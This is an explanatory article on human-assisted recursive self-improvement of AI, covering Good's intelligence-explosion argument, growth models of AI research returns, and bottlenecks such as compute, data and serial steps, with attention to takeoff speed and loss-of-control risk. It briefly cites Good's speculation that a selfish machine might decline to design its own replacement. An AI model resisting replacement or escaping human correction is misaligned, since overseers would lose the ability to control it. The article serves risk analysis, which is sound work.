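# Human-assisted self-improvement of AI and how its speed shapes global risk

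## What is recursive self-improvement, and what part do people play in it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at helping to build the next ones. To build a modern AI system, people write software, gather data, and train the system by running the software on the data for weeks or months, using large numbers of specialised chips. AI systems can help with much of this work. A model that writes good code can write some of the code that trains its successor. If the successor writes better code still, the model after it may arrive sooner or be a bigger improvement.

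So far, people set the goals, judge the results and do part of the research, an arrangement called a human-assisted loop. AI companies already use it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier.

How quickly such a loop could take AI from human ability to far beyond it is an open question, and the speed affects global risk in two opposite ways. A rise over eight months would leave governments and safety researchers very little time to react. A rise over fifteen years would give them time, but the world would remain exposed during those years to war, pandemics and any new weapons that less advanced AI makes possible.

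### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good outlined recursive self-improvement in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

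The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that later writers usually date to 1965. It runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
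4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplies the reasoning that leads from the third step to the fourth. In his reconstruction, a machine that designs better than any human can produce a better machine than the best one humans can produce. Since humans produced this machine, it can produce one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

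The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, as Chalmers acknowledges. Real abilities are more uneven than that. One system might solve every problem of moderate difficulty, while another solves most of the harder ones but fails badly on the rest. The first would be a better driver, and the second might be a better scientist. This objection weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the loop only requires systems to get better at AI research.

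The argument also assumes that machines do what they are capable of doing. Chalmers gives the name "defeaters" to whatever stops them: disasters, disinclination, active prevention. Good had already thought of disinclination in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. (His remedy was to let it improve itself, for example by growing larger.)

Good's reasoning shows that machines could go on improving machines, but not how fast, so its weakest point is the word "explosion". Suppose the first machine improves on the human level by 10 points, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Each machine is better than its parent, as the argument requires, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the general point that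 an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some input other than intelligence runs short.

### What there is to improve

A self-improving AI can work on many things besides its own code. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) gives the fullest list. It is a draft, and another version has David Denkenberger as co-author.

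The lowest level is hardware, which can be improved with faster processors, more of them, or chips made specially for AI. The next level is learning, which covers gathering data, training on it and, at the top end, learning how to learn. The third is code, where changes range from fixing bugs to adopting a new architecture. Turchin puts the system's goals at the top, although a change there is at least as likely to be a malfunction as an improvement. He adds two routes that don't change the individual system: acquiring outside resources such as money, and increasing the number of AIs, for instance by organising thousands of copies into something like a research institute.

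Turchin uses "recursive" only for cases in which the results of earlier improvements help make later ones, so not every gain on this list is recursive. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, surpassed the best human players after several hours of training against itself, but that training made it no better at designing game-playing programs.

Turchin expects each level to run into diminishing returns, but thinks that gains on different levels multiply. With about 30 sublevels and only a doubling on each, the total gain is 2 to the power of 30, or roughly a billion. The result depends almost entirely on his figures, which he calls guesses, so his inventory is much more useful as a list of places to look for gains than as a forecast. He mentions that compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions, gain about 20% from optimising their own code and then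 level off. If each of the 30 sublevels gained 20% instead of doubling, the total would be a factor of about 240.

The most important distinction for the speed of self-improvement is between hardware and software. Chan and colleagues define hardware as the quality and quantity of compute, the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Software is everything else that research can improve: algorithms, data, code and the way a laboratory organises its work. Each creates a feedback loop. AI can help design better chips that train better AI, and it can help find better training methods that produce better AI.

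The software loop is faster because it needs no manufacturing. Suppose an AI system finds a way to run itself on half the computing power. Its developer can almost immediately put twice as many copies to work on the next problem, using the chips it already owns. A better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and data centre construction, which Chan and colleagues estimate take years. Software has delays too, since a large training run can take three months or more. But a developer can often improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, and no comparable shortcut exists for a chip factory.

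### From tool to researcher

Turchin suggests treating the AI and the people working on it as a single self-improving unit, which fits the present situation better than Good's solitary machine does. His example was Google, which in 2018 had neural networks that designed other neural networks while people still did many of the steps. He noted that the speed of human thought limits how fast such an organisation can improve.

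How tight that limit is depends on how much of the work people still do. For example, the job of making a training run cheaper could be divided between people and AI in these four ways.

When AI is a **tool**, software shows an engineer where chips are idle, and the engineer works out what to do about it. When AI is an **assistant**, the engineer describes the fix, the AI writes the code, and the engineer reads it before using it. A **supervised researcher** gets a broader request, such as cutting the cost of training by a tenth. It proposes ideas, runs the experiments and reports the results, and people decide what to adopt. An **autonomous researcher** would itself choose to work on the cost of training, do the work and put the result into use, and progress would not slow down if people stopped taking part.

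These are points on a continuous range, and one company can be at several of them at once. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that assist with some major parts of AI research and carry out others on their own, which puts today's practice somewhere in the middle of the range.

Companies may not let AI do all the research it is capable of. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. People might keep their jobs well past that point because regulation requires it or because companies change their habits slowly. Their involvement would then be a choice that could be reversed.

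### An early attempt

People have tried a human-assisted loop of this general kind with computers that had little or no intelligence. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems. He planned to start with the team that built the tools, who would use them every day in their own work so that each improvement would help with the next. In 1968, in a single demonstration in San Francisco, the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email.

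Forty years later the economist Robin Hanson asked why this had not led to runaway improvement, in posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson observes that tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in circles. When the circles are short and the links strong, a whole set of tools can improve together very quickly. These bursts of improvement usually end soon, and by his count no more than three in history did much to change the growth rate of the world economy. Engelbart had short circles, a skilled team and a better idea than almost anyone of where computing was going. But his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

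Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights in addition to a few key ones, and these usually build up across a large community of builders and users. He doubts that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

This is only one case, and because the team lost its funding, its record is weak evidence of what it might have done with more money. Hanson's explanation is still plausible, but it may not apply to AI. Engelbart's tools helped people handle ideas, but people still had to come up with them. If AI systems can supply the thousands of small insights themselves, a single company running many copies might take the place of Hanson's large community. Otherwise, his account applies to AI too. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed at length over which to expect.

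### What the words mean

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues observe that some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover most tools ever made, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated the process. The narrower definition excludes any process in which people still take part.

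"Intelligence explosion" has both a strict and a looser meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is an ordinary property of some equations, and Chalmers quotes a simple example. Suppose AI systems working as researchers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and run on those faster computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics would stop this long before infinity, so in the strict sense the term describes a model rather than anything that could happen. Chan and colleagues use a much weaker definition, a dramatic acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less.

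The meaning of "takeoff", the usual word for the rise itself, varies just as much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term familiar, used "fast takeoff" to mean one that lasts minutes, hours or days. An eight-month rise that covered what would otherwise have been ten years of progress would be an intelligence explosion for Chan and colleagues but not for Cunningham and colleagues, and Bostrom would not have called it fast.

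From here on the terms have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | A dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less |
| Software intelligence explosion | An intelligence explosion that comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress that keeps accelerating without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs |
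| Bottleneck | An input or task that limits overall progress however fast everything else becomes |
| Takeoff | The period from AI that matches human experts at AI research to AI far beyond humans in most fields |
| Fast, moderate and slow takeoff | A takeoff of up to one year, of more than one and up to ten years, and of more than ten years |
| Loss of control | A situation in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them |
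| Global catastrophic risk | The chance of an event that does severe damage across the world, up to human extinction |
| Dominant threat | The threat that carries the largest share of the total probability of global catastrophe over a stated period |
| State risk | A risk that grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition |
| Step risk | A risk that the world runs once, in passing through a transition |

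By this definition, takeoff has probably not started. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's current flagship, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete.

The entry for dominant threat includes the words "over a stated period" because the length of the period can change which threat is dominant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a 0.5% chance of catastrophic war every year, which is a state risk, and a single 5% chance of disaster in the transition to far superhuman AI, which is a step risk. If the transition takes five years, the total risk of war is about 2.5%, and AI is the dominant threat. If it takes twenty years, the total risk of war is about 9.5%, and war is the dominant threat, even though its yearly risk and the risk from AI are the same as before.

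## Does improvement feed on itself or run down?

Good's argument allows each machine to be better than its parent by an amount that shrinks towards nothing. How long a takeoff lasts therefore depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, and introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron led to. The reaction died away if k was below 1 and grew exponentially if k was above 1. At k = 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reactor down after twenty-eight minutes.

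The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from short-lived fission products, and it could not keep going without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends both on how much the neutrons multiply each round and on how long a round takes.

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to AI. But economists now have models of AI research in which a number, r, plays much the same role as k. Most of these models leave out how long each round of improvement takes.

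### The growth equation

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 to describe how research drives growth in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues use this version for AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is the amount of research labour. One way to measure A is by the compute needed for training. If this year's methods can match last year's best model with a third of the compute, A has tripled.

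The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up research. At λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a team of constant size adds the same amount to A every month, so A's percentage growth falls unless the team keeps hiring.

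Full automation changes where the extra researchers come from:

1. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Halving the compute that each copy needs then doubles the research labour, so E is proportional to A.
2. Putting A in place of E turns the equation into dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant.
3. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β).
4. If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the rate falls.

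The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software quality doubles r times. At r = 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as good, which provides four times as many AI researchers, more than enough for the next doubling.

When r is below 1, A keeps rising for as long as the equation holds, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

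### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They use 4.5 months for the first doubling, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to halve the compute needed for training.

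For contrast, take an invented case with λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0. Each doubling then takes about 23% longer than the last. In months, the two cases run as follows:

| Doubling | Length (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | Time elapsed | Length (λ = 0.7, β = 1.0) | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
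| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 23.8 | 107 |

With r at 1.39, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. With r at 0.7, nine doublings take almost nine years.

The accelerating case cannot continue for long. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the total time can never exceed 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The equation implies infinitely many more doublings in the two months after the ninth, which would make A infinite. Chan and colleagues say this is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The equation must therefore fail before month 19, but it cannot be used to predict when.

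Improvement might feed on itself long enough to produce the tenfold speed-up, which would take nine doublings of software efficiency, a factor of only 512. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over the research. But that range is so wide that it mostly reflects how little is known about the limit.

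The 17-month figure is also less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The two exponents are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research institute Epoch AI. At λ = 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately with confidence, but hope that their ratio is more reliable.

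The timing depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio. If both exponents are half as large, r is still 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17.

Another simplification, starting the calculation from today's pace, makes 17 months look too long because it leaves out any jump at the moment of full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. If anything like that workforce appeared at once, the first doubling would probably take much less than 4.5 months.

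### Where estimates of r come from

When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If quality doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

The best-known evidence on effort comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found research effort rising steeply while its productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reported that research productivity for semiconductors was falling by about 6.8% a year.

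Whether this means the field is running down depends on what the extra researchers achieved. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to the paper, points out that chip density doubled about 25 times over the same period, an increase of more than 30 million-fold. The 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings, and dividing 25 by 4.2 gives an r of about 6. This figure is crude because it leaves out the rising cost of the researchers' equipment. Still, it shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Chip progress did not explode, because denser chips did not do the work of additional chip researchers.

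Ho and Whitfill estimated r for AI software in three fields. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors) and compared it with existing estimates of how fast the software improved. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide 90% intervals: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend below 1, so the data in those fields are compatible with improvement that runs down.

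Computer chess has a better record of output than the other fields, because ratings track the strength of programs over time. For the others, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates, and the one for chess is the lowest, at 0.83, with an interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs are a poor stand-in for language models, but the estimate for the field with the best data falls below the threshold, which is a little worrying for the case for acceleration.

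Counting papers is a weak way to measure research effort. For example, modern language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers misses that work. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count that included more academic research would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise r.

They also measured effort another way, using OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency tripled. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, as they suggest, r comes out just under 1. So for language models, changing how effort is measured is enough to move the central estimate from 1.9 to below the threshold.

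### Growing compute flatters the software

These estimates come from years in which AI developers were rapidly adding chips, and some of the apparent software progress may be due to the chips. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and fairly small ones when they train with little. As training runs grew, the gains from the transformer grew too, without anyone improving the design. With a fixed stock of chips, that kind of growth would end.

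Tadepalli cites an analysis that attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to changes that pay off more at larger scale. Those changes contributed a factor of 2,700 to a total improvement of 6,930 times, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. If only that remainder counted, r would be about 0.1. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, since researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still find new ideas that work well at that scale. But finding them may take a lot of compute. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research at the University of Chicago which found that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

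Ho and Whitfill make a rough correction for research that needs compute as well as labour. Holding compute fixed cuts each of their estimates by a factor of three, which puts all of them below 1.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. They leave out gains from later training and from the tools that developers build around a model, so total software progress is probably faster than assumed.

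### Efficiency is not capability

The derivation of r assumed that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. This is exactly true if A measures how efficiently an AI system uses compute when it runs, but the existing estimates measure how efficiently developers use compute to train one. More efficient training lets a developer build a more capable system with the same chips, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth.

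With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, progress accelerates only if each doubling of training efficiency has the same effect as having at least 1.65 times as many researchers. Below that, improvement runs down even though r, as people usually calculate it, is well above 1.

There are examples on both sides. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues make the converse point that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability could be worth far more than the equation allows.

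Tadepalli starts from the same objection, that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the single quantity A with two that feed back into research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

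Gains in efficiency and gains in capability can't substitute for each other. If efficiency rises quickly but capability hardly moves, AI does its share of the tasks with less and less compute, and progress soon depends on how fast people can do the rest. If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, so each task gets less compute. For progress to keep accelerating, the returns on efficiency and the returns on capability must both be above 1, and the smaller of the two sets the long-run pace.

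Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by dividing the logarithm of annual efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of annual staff growth at leading AI companies (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The estimate for capability uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli credits a little under half of the growth to software. If long tasks become rarer at a regular rate, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting estimate of the returns on capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

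Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range, 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. That share depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more useful finding is that efficiency gave the lower return in 80% of the draws. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this growth rate differ by a factor of about ten.

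The model leaves out the compute that experiments need and assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it doesn't describe a fully automated laboratory and can't replace the 17-month calculation. But it does suggest that r could be only slightly above 1, in which case the acceleration would be much less dramatic. In the simple equation with r = 1.07, β = 1 and the same first doubling of 4.5 months, each doubling takes only about 5% less time than the one before. Progress takes about seven years to become ten times as fast, and by then software has to be more than 100 trillion times as efficient as at the start. That is near the top of the range that Forethought assumes to be possible, so the improvement could easily run out first.

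### The time between rounds

In the growth equation, every improvement goes back into research at once, but in practice someone first has to write the code, run the experiments or train the next model. In the 17-month case, the third doubling takes less time than a three-month training run. That pace is still possible, because a single run could bring several doublings, but a smooth curve no longer describes it well.

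Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what changes when each trip round the loop takes time. He calls this time the generation time and distinguishes it from the doubling time. A loop that doubles A in one second and a loop that quadruples it in two seconds have the same doubling time, but their generation times differ. (Ord also uses the letter r, for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With the numbers from the 17-month case it too comes to 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1.)

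His main result has a short proof. If every round takes at least a week, only about a hundred rounds fit into two years. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end, however fast the gains grow. A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Rounds that halve in length each time shorten quickly enough, as in the example of ever-faster computers that Chalmers quotes. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shorten too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. If the rounds do shorten quickly enough, A reaches infinity even if each round adds the same fixed amount.

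This removes the infinity from the model, but progress can still be very fast. Suppose each round takes the same time and adds A² to A. Starting from 10, the next values are 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite. In the standard equation, any growth of this kind that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential growth without infinity is the more likely outcome, because the generation time can't shrink to zero.

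How short a round of improvement could get depends on what the AI is improving. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, improving pretraining could take months, and improving a scaffold (the software around a model that organises its work) could take seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else improves.

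From this he sketches a course he finds plausible. At first A grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and it flattens out when the software nears some limit. If rounds shrank from six months to one month and each still brought the same percentage gain, progress would end up six times as fast and stay there until the gains began to shrink.

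It would be hard to tell from growth figures alone which course AI was on. Ord imagines a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard equation, rising growth rates like these lead to infinity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would be finite at every date. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.

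## What could hold the loop back?

The 17-month calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that research needs only labour. Laboratories also need chips for experiments, data to train on, time for steps that can't overlap and, for now, people. If any of these runs short, extra AI labour may achieve very little.

### The work that people keep

Suppose people keep a share s of the work and AI does the rest k times as fast. The whole job then takes s + (1 − s)/k of the time it used to, so the overall speed-up is

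1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If people keep 20% of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the human part takes 20% of the original time and the AI part takes 8%, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would remove only that 8%, so research could never go more than 5 times as fast.

| Share people keep | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
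| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When people still do half the work, making AI ten times faster again is almost worthless. At 1% it is worth a great deal.

Economists call the same idea the "weak links" argument when they apply it to a whole economy. A car factory with unlimited engines but a fixed supply of wheels can't build many more cars. On this view, growth cannot keep accelerating while some essential tasks lag, however fast others improve. Tadepalli notes that this is why the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues treated full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

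The best reply is that s, the human share of the work, can keep shrinking. The ceiling is 1/s, so it doubles whenever s halves. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete removes 60% of the remaining human work. Two doublings would then cut a 20% share to 3.2% and raise the ceiling from 5 to about 31. At the recent pace, that would take under nine months, or about 19 months if only the part of the trend that comes from software continued. This assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate, but choosing between two research directions might take an experienced person ten minutes and still be among the last things AI does well.

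Laboratories can also reorganise the work so that it needs less human time. If a senior researcher spends a day choosing which five of a hundred ideas to test, a laboratory with cheap enough AI labour and chips can test all hundred instead. The formula doesn't allow for such substitutions, but Tadepalli's model does. With the model's central setting, the ceiling for a 20% human share rises from 5 to about 62, although research would only approach that figure with practically unlimited AI labour. The setting comes from a model of automation across the whole economy, so it may not fit AI laboratories.

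Reorganisation could also add work for people. If they have to check what AI produces, ten times the output could mean much more checking, and the formula would be too optimistic. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers often can't tell whether a training method works without trying it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its products. If those experiments are indispensable, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

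The counter-argument is that better researchers can make up for limited compute by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this is possible by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and an explosion again depends on whether r is above 1. If it is below 1, the chips cap research however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that a constant team of humans could set it off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

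They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. During this period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily substitute compute for staff should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions should not. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

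Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading models of its day, so experiments need more compute as those models grow. It gives an estimate of −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

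The two versions give different results because they use prices that moved in opposite directions. Relative to wages, a unit of compute became much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so quickly. In both versions, spending shifted from staff towards compute. If the companies were buying raw compute, they were shifting towards the input that was getting cheaper, as you'd expect when one input can replace the other. If they were buying large experiments, they were shifting towards the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

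Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption forces the number of near-frontier experiments to stay constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the 90% figure for OpenAI. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the first estimate falls below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculate compute prices differently.

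A value just below 1 would not hold research back much, though. If labour and compute start with equal weight in their equation, unlimited labour with fixed compute can raise research effort up to roughly 300-fold at an elasticity of 0.89, but only 2-fold at 0.5. So a compute bottleneck could exist but not matter for the first few years of an acceleration.

Small experiments are the most promising way around a shortage of computing power. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones, and that more research might improve the extrapolation. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu argue that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion, and that the extrapolation would have to keep improving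 to do so.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way progress could continue with a fixed stock of chips. Past improvements helped mostly in large training runs, perhaps because developers were building ever larger runs and looked for methods that suited them. If they couldn't add chips, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

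### Data

Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that are better than they are. Some apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data. For instance, filtering low-quality text out of a training set brings a large gain, but probably only once.

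In mathematics and coding, developers have partly escaped this limit by having models learn from whether their own attempts at a problem succeed. AI research suits this method unusually well, because an AI agent can change training code, run it and measure whether it got faster. An agent working on biology may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result.

Data might therefore affect which abilities the loop improves more than whether the loop continues. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become superhuman at optimising code, and improve itself faster and faster, while improving only slowly at work whose results are hard to check. That would be a software intelligence explosion without a takeoff, at least until the gains spread. They might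 spread suddenly, for example if the narrow system discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

### Steps that cannot overlap

Long training runs limit how often a laboratory can start the next round of improvement with a new model. Developers can update an existing model between runs. They can also use gains in efficiency to shorten the runs, but this leaves less of those gains for making the model better. A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can help.

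The same difficulty affects research in general. In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion, so a large enough team could reach any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. For example, he argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify a change, make it, test it and then start on the next.

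He proposes that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using many of them at once. He calls the latter parallelization technology. One example is software that divides a project among a team of AI agents and combines their results. Better technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time, but developing it is itself research and faces the same limit. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast this technology improves:

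- If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual result stands, and progress explodes when r is above 1.
- If it improves faster than AI technology itself but more slowly than the number of researchers, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may give a faster growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

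AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large jump when AI takes over from people, though a one-time jump still leaves a ceiling. Progress could also come from smarter researchers instead of more of them, which would avoid much of the coordination problem. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. He still considers a technological explosion probable after full automation. He argues mainly that we can't tell from historical values of r when it would come.

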